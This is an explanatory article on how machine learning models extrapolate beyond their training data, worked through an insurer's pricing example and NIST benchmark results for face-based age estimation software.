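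The check has to come before any step that alters the age. TensorFlow's tool can examine data before and after such steps. If the insurer checked only the output of a scaler with clipping, the 78-year-old's age would already be 1, which is a valid value, so the check would not flag it.

Someone also has to choose the range, and several tools will suggest one from existing data. *Validating data with the CLI*, from the documentation for the Python validation library Pandera, includes a schema with ranges suggested this way. It limits an identification number to values from 1 to 3 and a name to between three and five letters, so it would reject a customer named Patricia. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes another tool that profiles a dataset and suggests rules from the results.

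Pandera's *Schema Inference* calls automatically generated schemas rough drafts and advises against using them without changes. TensorFlow's developers describe theirs as a best effort that users should review. If the insurer skipped that review, a schema copied from its records could set the limits for age at 18 and 65. The software would then reject a real customer of 78 as a data error because the old records included no one that age.

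A rejection can at least prompt someone to investigate. *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer's summary of the Google paper, reports that when the tool finds an unknown value, it suggests that the user consider adding it to the schema. That may be enough to fix the problem for a new country code. If the insurer raised the limit to 120, the 78-year-old would pass the check and the alert would stop, but the model would still have no data about anyone over 65.

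The insurer needs two ranges, one for ages that customers can have and one for ages that the training data cover. If someone enters 780, the website can ask for the age again. If someone enters 78, the code can accept the age and refer the customer to a member of staff for a quote. Only customers aged 18 to 65 would get a price directly from the model.

Even two carefully chosen ranges will miss some gaps. Checks on single fields would accept the 64-year-old on a six-month cruise, and the insurer's old file would pass because every age in it is between 18 and 120.

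## What a model predicts beyond its training range

Even if the insurer's code passes the number 78 to the model unaltered, the model still has to predict a cost that the records don't determine. Its prediction therefore depends on the model's form, meaning the family of rules available to the fitting procedure. Two models that both match the old records almost perfectly can predict costs that differ by a factor of two for the same 78-year-old.

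### One customer, four predictions

In this constructed example, a customer's expected claims, in pounds, follow an exact rule:

expected cost = 20 + 0.02 × (age − 18)²

That gives £20 at age 18, £64 at 65 and £92 at 78. The training records cover ages 18 to 65 evenly and contain no noise, so each one shows the true expected cost. Real claims are very noisy, but leaving out the noise isolates the effect of the missing ages. Four kinds of model trained on these records give the following predictions.

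| | Age 65 | Age 78 | Age 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected cost | £64 | £92 | £124 |
| Decision tree | £64 | £64 | £64 |
| Straight line fitted by least squares | £57 | £69 | £80 |
| Neural network that continues its slope at 65 | £64 | £89 | £111 |
| Gaussian process with a constant mean of £35 | £64 | £43 | £37 |

The network comes closest here only because the true cost keeps rising after 65. If costs levelled off at 65 instead, the training records and all four sets of predictions would not change, but the tree would be right about the 78-year-old and the network would be about £24 too high.

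### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts customers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are older than 64.5. It then predicts each customer's cost as the average for the training customers in the same group. All its age thresholds lie between ages in the records, so a woman of 78 answers every question as a 65-year-old would and gets the same £64 prediction. Engineers often require a minimum group size to make the averages more stable. If the oldest group then covered ages 60 to 65, her prediction would fall to about £60.

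Most working systems combine many trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With age as the only input, the predictions of both methods stay constant beyond 65. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that a random forest and three popular boosting programs cannot predict a value above the largest in their training data.

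A random forest cannot predict a value above the maximum in its training data because it averages past values, but boosted trees can when they meet a new combination of inputs. For the 64-year-old on a six-month cruise, a boosted model might add the extra cost of being 64 to the extra cost of a long trip and predict a total higher than any in the records. The accuracy of that total depends on whether the two costs add up in practice.

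The flat line comes from predicting a single average in each group, which not all trees do. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a tree with a separate Gaussian process in every group. As an input moves away from the group's training examples, the prediction shifts from the group average to an average chosen in advance for the Gaussian process. The extrapolation is no longer flat, but far from the data it depends on that assumed average.

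### Straight lines and curves

The least-squares line is the straight line with the smallest average squared error on the records:

predicted cost = 12.6 + 0.94 × (age − 18)

The line's prediction is about £7 too low at ages 18 and 65, and almost £4 too high in the middle. At 78 it predicts £69, which is £23 too low. Unlike with the tree, engineers can see a warning sign within the training range, because a plot of the line's errors against age shows an obvious curve.

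If they added the square of age as an input, the model would recover the true rule and predict £92, because the true rule happens to have that form. If costs levelled off after 65, the same curve would be £28 too high.

Noise would also make the curve less reliable, since a small error in its bend causes a prediction error that grows quickly with age. If the engineers estimated the coefficient as 0.025 instead of 0.02 and got everything else right, the prediction would be less than £3 too high at age 41 but £18 too high at age 78.

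### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, which is its prediction before it has any data, and adjusts that prediction using training examples similar to the new input. Engineers often use a constant prior mean, such as the average cost in the records, about £35 here. Customers whose ages are further from those in the training data resemble the training customers less, so their predictions return to £35.

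The speed depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, and especially on its length scale, which sets how fast similarity fades with distance. For a kernel in which similarity fades exponentially, the prediction d years past 65 is:

prediction = 35 + (64 − 35) × e^(−d/ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length scale in years. The woman of 78 is 13 years past the edge of the training data, so her prediction is £37 with a length scale of 5, £43 with 10 and £57 with 50. With this kernel, she is always predicted to be cheaper to insure than someone of 65. A smoother kernel can continue the rising trend for a few years before the prediction turns back.

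The prior mean matters just as much. A mean of zero is common, and with a length scale of 10 it would cut the prediction for the woman of 78 to about £17. A mean that changes with the input can give better predictions. In *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), a mean function based on physics followed the trend in the extrapolation region reasonably well, while a constant-mean version moved back towards its constant. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a way to learn both the mean and the kernel from earlier cases of the same process. The insurer could try this if it had cost curves from other markets with records past 65, but it would be assuming that its own customers follow a similar pattern.

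A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which normally grows with distance from the data. In the nuclear-physics study, the predicted errors of the constant-mean version increased substantially outside the range of the training and test data. A large predicted error is a useful warning if the insurer's software shows it to someone, but an assistant that displays only the central prediction would quote £43 without the warning.

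### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A small network with age as its only input computes:

f(age) = b + a₁ × max(0, w₁ × age + c₁) + … + aₘ × max(0, wₘ × age + cₘ)

Each unit adds one bend to an otherwise straight line. Training places and adjusts the bends until the line follows the records closely. Beyond the last bend, the predictions follow an exactly straight line.

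In the worked example, the true cost rises by £1.88 a year at 65. A network that has learned this slope and has no bends beyond 65 predicts £64.18 + 13 × £1.88 = £88.62 at 78. The true curve keeps getting steeper, so the error grows with the square of the distance from 65, reaching about £3 at 78 and £12.50 at 90.

The network may not continue that slope. A unit that switches on only at age 70 outputs zero for every training record, so fitting those records doesn't change its random starting values. Those values can still affect the prediction at age 78. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values could therefore make the same predictions for every customer in the records but different predictions for the 78-year-old.

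Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this behaviour in general. They proved that, along any straight path away from the origin, where all inputs are zero, the network's predictions approach a straight line. In symbols, if v is a direction, t the distance along it and h a further step:

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h as t grows

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The possible difference between the network's slope and β roughly halves each time the distance t doubles.

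The proof assumes a two-layer network fitted by gradient descent to minimise squared error. It also assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random values and learns in infinitely small steps. No insurer's network meets these conditions. The theorem also doesn't establish that β equals the slope at the edge of the data, so the £89 in the worked example is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof.

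Experiments on ordinary networks support the general pattern. Xu and colleagues varied the depth, width, learning rate and batch size, then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. R² was above 0.99 every time, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the range. As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions that they could learn within the range.

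The networks did much better when the true relation was a straight line. According to a second theorem, a network of the same idealised kind recovers a linear relation everywhere, given enough examples, if the training data include examples in every direction from the origin. Raw ages from 18 to 65 don't meet this condition because they all lie on one side of zero. If engineers subtract the average age first, the data cover both directions, younger and older than average. With trip length as a second input, the data would also need to include older customers on long trips, older customers on short ones, and every other combination.

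In the experiments, errors were small when the training data covered all directions and much larger when it covered only some, for instance because one input had the same value in every training example. The cost rule in the worked example is quadratic, so a ReLU network would not follow it at age 90 even if the training data covered every direction within the original age range.

Other kinds of units extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolated well when its units resembled the true function. For example, two-layer networks whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic relation, but four-layer networks of the same units could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. An engineer who doesn't know the true relation cannot tell from the records which kind of unit to choose.

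### Pretrained models for tables

Engineers can now also use models pretrained on huge numbers of other tables. The best known is TabPFN, which takes the insurer's records and the new customer's details together and returns a range of likely costs without a separate fitting step. The developers trained its second version, TabPFNv2, on about 130 million artificial datasets (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, *TabPFN*, 2025). These covered many possible relations between inputs and answers, so one might hope the model has learned how curves usually continue.

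Zhang and colleagues tested this with a set-up much like the worked example. They gave TabPFNv2 and a Gaussian process 11 or 31 noisy points between −1 and 1, then asked for predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. The true functions included x². Outside the training range, TabPFNv2's predictions stayed roughly at the level of the last training points, as a tree's would. The Gaussian process's predictions quickly returned to zero, its prior mean.

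Both models also gave ranges meant to contain 95% of new observations. The researchers repeated each test on 100 generated datasets and counted how often the ranges contained new observations from outside the training interval.

| True function and number of training points | TabPFNv2 | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 11 points | 93% | 56% |
| Straight line, 31 points | 98% | 72% |
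| Quadratic, 11 points | 43% | 4% |
| Quadratic, 31 points | 68% | 8% |

TabPFNv2 did better because its predicted ranges were much wider. For the quadratic function with 31 points, their average width was about 12 units, compared with 2. Inside the training interval, its ranges for the same function contained 94% of observations, so testing only there would not have revealed the drop outside it.

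The test goes much further from the training data than most customers would. If −1 and 1 stand for ages 18 and 65, age 78 is at about 1.55 and 4.5 stands for age 147. The percentages are averages over that whole stretch, so they probably make both models look worse than they would be for a 78-year-old woman.

*From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts TabPFNv2 to forecasting, offers an explanation for the flat predictions. During pretraining, the developers split each artificial dataset at random, showed the model one part and trained it to predict the other. Because both parts came from the same distribution, the answers usually lay within the range of those already shown. The model therefore learned mostly from filling gaps between examples and rarely from continuing a trend. The paper calls this limitation structural, which suggests that giving the model more of the insurer's records would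 not remove it.

The same version performs well when the mix of inputs changes but the inputs stay within the range of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real datasets on aircraft-wing noise and concrete strength, using 70% of each, and drew test cases from the rest so that some kinds of case were more common than in training. TabPFNv2 had the lowest average squared error in all four tests. In one of the concrete tests its error was 2.56, compared with 5.28 for the next-best method, boosted trees that gave more weight to the kinds of case common in the test. A strong result under this kind of shift therefore doesn't show that a model can predict accurately for an age absent from its training data.

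### Following a trend without finding the rule

Newer versions may not be as flat. Cheng and colleagues built their TabularMath benchmark from 114 mathematical problems, 100 of them from a collection of school-level word problems. They turned each problem into a table and used a program to calculate every answer exactly. One illustration is a shop price that depends on a base price, a discount and a tax rate. A model receives the inputs and answers but not the program.

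In the main test, each model learned from 102 rows and had to answer 26 others. The researchers chose the 26 rows either at random or by taking those with the largest answers. In the second case, 96% of the correct answers were higher than any in training. A prediction counted as correct if it rounded to the right whole number. The table shows results for the 100 school-level problems, including the median R² for the large answers. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average of the correct answers.

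| Method | Correct, random rows | Correct, largest answers | Median R², largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Straight line | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Quadratic formula | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Search for a formula (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

Always guessing the highest training answer scored an R² of −1.67 on the largest answers, and TabPFN v2 did only a little better. This is consistent with the flat extrapolation in Zhang and colleagues' test. Version 2.5 clearly followed the trend upwards, but it still got every large answer wrong in 70 of the 100 problems.

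R² and exact accuracy can differ this much because R² compares the size of the errors with the spread of the answers, while exact accuracy counts only predictions that are exactly right. If a model's predictions are all £1 too high for answers that range over hundreds of pounds, its R² will be close to 1 and its exact accuracy zero. An error of £1 hardly matters when estimating expected insurance claims, so R² is the more relevant score there. Exact accuracy matters more for a fixed fee or a tax calculation, because the customer needs the exact figure.

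More data from the familiar range did little to improve predictions outside it. When Cheng and colleagues increased the total number of rows from 128 to 2,048, TabPFN v2.5 gained 22.5 percentage points on random rows but only 0.4 on the largest answers, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The form of the model mattered much more. On the 19 problems that followed a quadratic rule, a quadratic formula got every large answer right, TabPFN v2.5 got 6.5% right, and a straight line got none. On 14 linear problems, the straight line got everything right and TabPFN v2.5 got 33.5%. PySR, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did well on most kinds of problem.

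This comparison favours formula-based methods in two ways. The data contain no noise and come from computer programs, many of which amount to short formulas, whereas nobody knows whether travel claims follow one. The formula-based methods also received only the basic numerical inputs, while TabPFN and the trees received an average of 45 columns, many of them derived and not needed for the formulas. PySR did much worse on problems from a mathematics competition, answering 15.7% of the large cases correctly.

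The benchmark also differs from the insurer's problem because it withholds rows with large answers from training, rather than rows with unfamiliar inputs. In 82% of the test rows, every basic input was within its training range. A 78-year-old customer is a harder case in that respect because her age is outside the training range.

Cheng and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose language model, the table as text and asked it for the missing numbers. It answered 39% of the large cases correctly, but its results were close to all or nothing, with every large answer right in 32 problems and every one wrong in 49. A few correct quotes from such a model would be little evidence that it had found the right rule for a different product.

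### Smaller losses on real populations

Losses are often much smaller in tests on real data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine pretrained models examples from one population and tested them on another. One task was to predict which children had high blood lead levels, and the two populations differed in household poverty. Another was to predict who would vote in the South using data from other US regions. The third was about loan repayment and changed the proportion of borrowers who repaid.

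The researchers scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They report that scores fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest falls in the lead task. According to the abstract, every model got worse, but a breakdown in the paper shows that in a few cases a model did slightly better on the new population.

The paper also finds no sign that pretraining on real data makes models more robust. That comparison is hard to rely on because it counts TabPFNv2 as pretrained on real data, but Zhang and colleagues describe its pretraining data as artificial.

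The small losses are consistent with the larger failures above. The new populations probably overlapped heavily with the old ones in most details, so the models were seldom predicting far outside their training data. ROC-AUC also measures only the order of the predictions. If a model predicted half the true risk for every older customer but still ranked those customers correctly, it would get a perfect score on a test of older customers alone, even though the insurer would undercharge all of them.

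### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Some models choose between options instead of predicting a number. Suppose the insurer's assistant uses a neural network to decide whether to offer a customer the standard policy or send a medical questionnaire. The network calculates a score for each option, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in option k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all options)

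Engineers often read the result as the probability that option k is right. With only two options, the result depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%, and if option k leads by 3, it is about 95%.

In a made-up example, the standard policy leads by 0.4 for a customer aged 65, and the lead grows by 0.1 with each further year because the ReLU network's output continues in a straight line. The network's confidence in the standard policy is then 60% at 65, 85% at 78 and 95% at 90. If someone types 780 by mistake, the confidence is so close to 100% that a computer will normally display it as exactly 100%. Confidence rises as the ages get further from those in the training records, even though the records contain no data on any of these ages.

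Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from their training data in nearly every direction. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two highest scores change at the same rate, the gap between them keeps growing, and softmax turns that growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

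The theorem requires that no two options have the same formula, apart from a constant, in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "nearly" excludes special directions in which scores rise at exactly the same rate.

The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and this condition is more important in practice. Pixel values in a photograph are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. It also doesn't apply to age bands encoded as zeros and ones, or to clipped ages.

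Because of the theorem, high confidence can't be treated as evidence that the network has seen similar customers, which is a problem for detectors that identify unfamiliar inputs by low confidence. The theorem doesn't specify how far beyond the training range an input must be before confidence becomes high. A raw age of 78 is only 1.2 times 65, which may not be far enough. The theorem also doesn't show that the confident answer is wrong.

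A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the confidence at age 90 falls from 95% to 81%. But the gap between the scores still grows with age, so the model still reaches 95% confidence at an older age.

Some classifiers become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to how close an input is to a particular training example. Far from all the examples, the responses fade to almost nothing, so all the scores approach zero and softmax gives each of the two options about 50%. Hein and colleagues also changed the training of ordinary networks by adding images of random noise and penalising confident answers to them. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and lowered it on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original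 task stayed similar.

### When networks fall back on a constant answer

Image and text networks often move toward a single constant prediction as inputs become less like their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report this pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and sketches of familiar objects.

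This constant was usually close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each category a confidence equal to its share of the training data. If the categories are equally common, the network ends up giving them roughly equal confidence.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the signals inside the network. Familiar inputs produce patterns that later layers respond to strongly. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on biases, which are fixed numbers the network adds for every input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an answer close to the best constant.

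Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit. An odd photograph still has pixel values in the normal range, and it can produce a weaker signal inside the network than a familiar one. The insurer's pricing model, which has a few numerical inputs, is closer to the settings in which predictions continue in a straight line. A network that reads customers' messages or photographs is more likely to revert to a constant prediction. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images altered specifically to fool a network, and say they cannot yet predict exactly when the effect will occur.

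A constant answer is cautious only by the standard used in training. If a network is trained to predict travel claims by minimising squared error, the best constant is the training average, so a network that fell back on it would predict a cost of about £35 for a woman of 78. Kang and colleagues got more useful behaviour by adding an option to abstain. They trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same one would earn an average of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The networks tended to abstain more as the inputs became less familiar.

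### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Engineers often train several models and treat agreement between them as a sign that the answer is reliable. Suppose five decision trees with different settings give the 78-year-old costs of £60, £62, £63, £64 and £64. The predictions are close together, but all five are well below the true cost of £92 because the training data included nobody that old.

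The average squared error of the five trees splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + spread between the models

866.6 = 864.4 + 2.2

The insurer can calculate the spread, 2.2, because it knows all five predictions. It cannot calculate the 864.4 without knowing what customers aged 78 cost. In this example, the spread is less than 1% of the total.

The usual argument for checking whether models agree is that training makes their predictions similar on familiar inputs but lets them differ elsewhere. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) presents this as a hypothesis to test for deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks. The argument depends on the models differing in ways that affect how they extrapolate. Retraining the same kind of model with new random settings leaves most of its assumptions in place, so five trees all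 repeat their last value, and five ReLU networks may continue much the same slope.

Researchers usually demonstrate the hypothesis on small, simple datasets, according to *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). The paper tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Here too, disagreement between networks was a poor way to recognise unfamiliar images, in all three main comparisons.

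Comparing different kinds of model is more informative. The four models in the worked example predict costs from £43 to £89 for the 78-year-old woman. From a spread that wide, the insurer could tell that its records are not enough to determine her cost, but it could not tell what the cost is. The four predictions average about £66, and the true cost is higher than all of them.

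## Automated age checks for the youngest and oldest users

Face-based age estimation software takes a photograph and returns an age, whereas the insurer's model took age as an input. A shop can use the software to decide who may buy alcohol at a self-checkout, and a website can use it to keep children away from adult material. If the training photographs include nobody over 65, the model lacks examples of both older faces and correct answers above 65.

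### From photograph to decision

Developers train age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, 2024). When the software checks someone's age, one part finds the face in the picture, and another, usually a neural network, estimates an age from the pixels, such as 36.4 years. The software doesn't need to identify the person, so it can delete the photograph immediately afterwards.

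The system then applies a simple rule to the estimated age. In the UK, where the minimum age for buying alcohol is 18, many retailers follow a policy called Challenge 25, under which only customers who appear to be under 25 must show identification. The seven-year margin allows for estimates that are a few years out.

A false positive occurs when someone under 18 gets an estimate of 25 or more and is allowed to buy wine. A false negative occurs when an adult gets an estimate below 25 and has to show a driving licence. Neither error is likely to affect the fictional woman of 78, since the software would have to underestimate her age by 54 years to challenge her. An error in her age would matter more if the system granted something to older people, such as a pensioner's discount.

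Hanaoka and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests this software. The August 2025 edition of their report covers 33 algorithms and about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The table gives the share of teenagers in the immigration office photographs whom each of four algorithms placed at or above the threshold.

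| Software | Aged 14, threshold 25 | Aged 17, threshold 25 | Aged 17, threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Yoti, third version | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| ROC, second version | 0.4% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

A higher threshold stops more teenagers but also challenges more adults. If every age from 18 to 71 is counted equally, Regula's software would challenge 12.6% of adults at a threshold of 25 and 19.0% at 28. Almost all of these challenges come from the threshold itself rather than from errors in estimating age. Ages 18 to 24 make up 7 of the 54 ages, so software that estimated every age correctly would challenge 13.0% of adults at 25, and 18.5% at 28.

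Picture quality can matter as much as the choice of threshold. At border crossings, officers photograph travellers with a webcam, often at an angle or against a bright background. Yoti's third version classified 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over in the immigration-office photographs, but 19.7% in the border photographs.

Hanaoka and colleagues found that most age-estimation algorithms very rarely fail to return an estimate, and they point out that a deep neural network will process any grid of pixels, whatever it shows. The software therefore estimates an age even for a toddler or a 95-year-old woman.

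### NIST's results by age

NIST's main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. In NIST's 2014 study, the best algorithm had an error of 4.3 years on about six million visa photographs and came within five years of the true age 67% of the time. By November 2026, the best algorithm had an error of 2.3 years on the same collection and came within three years 71% of the time.

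The November figures come from *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, an analysis of NIST's data by the trade publication Biometric Update. It covers people aged 0 to 90 and compares up to 61 algorithms, using the best one from each developer.

| Age group | Lowest average error | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and under | 0.91 years (Rigrai) | 0.93 years (Regula) |
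| 13 to 17 | 1.45 years (Innovatrics) | 1.47 years (Idemia) |
| 18 to 64 | 2.6 years (ROC) | 2.9 years (Idemia) |
| 65 and over | 3.0 years (Onfido) | 3.2 years (Incode) |
| All ages | 2.3 years (ROC) | 2.4 years (Idemia) |

NIST's own report shows the same rise in error from childhood to adulthood. For the most accurate algorithm, Hanaoka and colleagues give an error of 0.34 years, about four months, for babies under one and 3.5 years for people aged 30.

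No product has all the best figures in the table. Regula comes closest for the youngest and oldest groups, with figures of 0.93 and 3.3 years. The figure for people aged 65 and over also depends on the ages of the visa applicants, because each photograph counts equally. If most of the older applicants were in their late sixties, the figure is a poor guide to results for people of 90. An earlier analysis, Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, found that Onfido's software led at ages 69 to 77 and a version of Idemia's led at 80 to 87.

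The photographs also limit how widely the results apply. NIST (2026) describes them as images from US consular offices in Mexico, most taken live and some copied from printed photographs. A shop that serves customers from all over the world, or mounts its camera above the till, would need a test closer to its own conditions.

### Why estimates move towards the middle

*Beyond accuracy* also reports that software generally tends to overestimate younger people's ages and underestimate older people's. There is a statistical reason to expect this even from well-made software, because a photograph seldom determines someone's exact age.

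Suppose that a certain face would suit a person of 70 or a person of 80 equally well, and that the training data contain nine people of 70 with such faces for every one of 80. A model that minimises its average squared error will answer with the average age of the people who look like this:

(9 × 70 + 1 × 80) / 10 = 71

The estimate of 71 is one year too high for the 70-year-olds but nine years too low for the 80-year-old. If the training data had equal numbers of both ages, the estimate would be 75.

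The same effect operates across the whole age range. If ages and errors in apparent age both follow bell curves, the best estimate by this standard is:

estimate = w × apparent age + (1 − w) × average age in the training data

w = S² / (S² + e²)

Here S is the standard deviation of ages in the training data, and e is the standard deviation of the difference between how old people look and how old they are. In a constructed example, the average training age is 35, S is 15 years and e is 5, so w is 0.9. A 10-year-old who looks 10 gets an estimate of 12.5, and a 78-year-old who looks 78 gets 73.7. If the training ages are more tightly bunched, with S at 10 years, w falls to 0.8 and the estimates become 15 and 69.4.

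This pull towards the middle exists even when the training data match the customers perfectly, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that an age range is missing. A gap in the data can make the pull much stronger. A model that estimates age by averaging ages from its training data can't give an answer above 65 if nobody in that data is older. A neural network can, but image networks often fall back towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, and for ages that constant would usually be near the middle.

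Averaging is probably not the only cause. If software gets a newborn baby's age wrong, it can only overestimate it. Some software also tends to overestimate age in general. On the visa photographs in NIST's August 2025 edition, 30 of the 33 algorithms overestimated age on average. *Beyond accuracy* measures the direction of the errors but does not test any explanation for them.

Overestimating young users' ages is harmful because it can let them past age limits. Under Challenge 25, which requires ID from anyone who looks under 25, a 17-year-old whose age is overestimated by two or three years would still be asked for ID. A website that admits anyone with an estimated age of 13 or more has no such margin, and the estimate for the 10-year-old in the example is 12.5, only half a year below the limit.

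### Shufti's new version

Shufti, a company that sells identity checks, first entered NIST's evaluation in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Rizwan (2026), in *Shufti’s NIST Age Estimation Debut*, the company's own account, acknowledged that the results varied more for very young people and older adults. The November update included a second version:

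| Group | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults of 65 and over | 10.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Children | 2.9 years | 11.9 years |
| All ages | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

Although the new version has a worse overall score, it would work better than the old one for a business whose customers are mostly pensioners, and far worse for a children's service.

The average error of 11.9 years for children must come mostly from those whom the software took for much older people, because software can underestimate a 6-year-old's age by at most six years. If a model never returned an age below 18, and the children were spread evenly over ages 0 to 12, their average age would be about 6.5 and the average error about 11.5 years, which is close to Shufti's figure.

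This result could come from training data without young children, a lower limit on the ages the program may return, a fault in how it crops small faces, or a decision to tune the model for adults even if that made it less accurate for children. The first version's error of 2.9 years suggests that it had learned something about children's faces, so if they are missing from the training data now, Shufti may have removed them or given them less weight.

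A lack of children in the training data doesn't easily explain another result. On airport photographs, at the threshold of 25, the second version's false-positive rate fell by more than half for boys, to 2.9%, but rose to 13.8% for girls. Whatever Shufti changed had different effects by sex as well as by age.

NIST cannot determine the cause, because it does not see the training data. Developers send it compiled programs, and Hanaoka and colleagues say they do not ask what is in the accompanying data files. In 2014, NIST also tested software as shipped, without training it. To establish the cause, Shufti would have to publish the ages of the people in its training data, or retrain the model with more children and change nothing else.

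A new version can improve accuracy at one age without losing it at another. Innovatrics rose from 24th place to first in the ranking for teenagers in the same update, while its overall and adult results hardly changed.

### Yoti's wider age range

Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, has published self-reported accuracy figures, first for ages 13 to 60 and later for ages 6 to 70. Buyers can now see results for younger children and people in their sixties, but not how many photographs of either group Yoti used for training. The averages for the two ranges also compare poorly, because the added children's ages tend to be easier to estimate and the added adults' ages harder.

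NIST independently tested three versions of the software, which Yoti submitted in September 2023, September 2024 and July 2025. On immigration-office photographs, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 whom the software estimated to be 25 or older fell from 9.0% to 6.3% and then 5.6%. The average error for women aged 51 to 80 fell from 3.8 years to 3.7 and then 3.3. That group includes people older than 70, the upper limit of Yoti's published range, so the limit doesn't mean that the software fails at 71. NIST's figures don't show whether new photographs or a better model caused the improvement.

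Yoti's results on its own selfies look much better. Biometric Update, citing a November 2026 Yoti white paper, reports that raising the threshold from 21 to 25 cut the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed from 1.10% to 0.04%. In NIST's test of the July 2025 version, 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys passed. The software may have improved since, but Yoti also trains its models mainly on close-cropped selfies and says that results are directly comparable only when image conditions are similar.

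If that explains the difference, Yoti's software has a gap in the types of photograph it covers, separate from any gap in ages. A website that asks people to take a selfie can give Yoti's figures some weight, but a shop with a ceiling camera should give them much less.

### Are older faces harder to date?

Older people's ages may be harder to estimate however many photographs a developer collects. Children's faces change quickly from year to year, while two people of 70 can have aged very differently because of sun, illness or chance. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute the rise in error with age to wider variation in the signs of ageing. They add that the rise is much larger for some algorithms, perhaps because developers concentrate on younger customers.

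The best age-estimation algorithms are most accurate for children, although developers probably have fewer photographs of children than of adults to train on. If so, the amount of training data cannot be the only thing that affects accuracy. Among adults, the lowest error rises only from 2.6 years for ages 18 to 64 to 3.0 years for ages 65 and over, and real differences between faces could easily explain this modest increase.

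But difficulty cannot explain why algorithms differ so much on the same older faces. These are the average errors, in years, for women in NIST's immigration-office photographs:

| Software | Aged 18–30 | Aged 31–50 | Aged 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode, second version | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Regula | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Neurotechnology, second version | 3.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Youverse | 3.7 | 7.3 | 12.3 |

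Youverse's software is almost as accurate as Incode's for women under 31, but its error for the oldest group is 12.3 years, four times Incode's 3.1. Because both were tested on the same photographs, the difficulty of the faces can account for at most about 3 years of Youverse's error, and the other nine or so come from the software. A shortage of older faces in the training data is a natural explanation, but a decision to optimise for young adults would produce the same results. Both may well be true, since a company that sells checks for age limits has little reason to pay for photographs of older people.

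Some error also seems to be specific to the individual. NIST bought 1,991 daily self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took in a consistent pose between the ages of 20 and 43, which is well inside any plausible training range. The 33 algorithms' average errors on these photos ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years. The estimates tended to be too high. Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that something about his appearance, or something outside the face, may be responsible.

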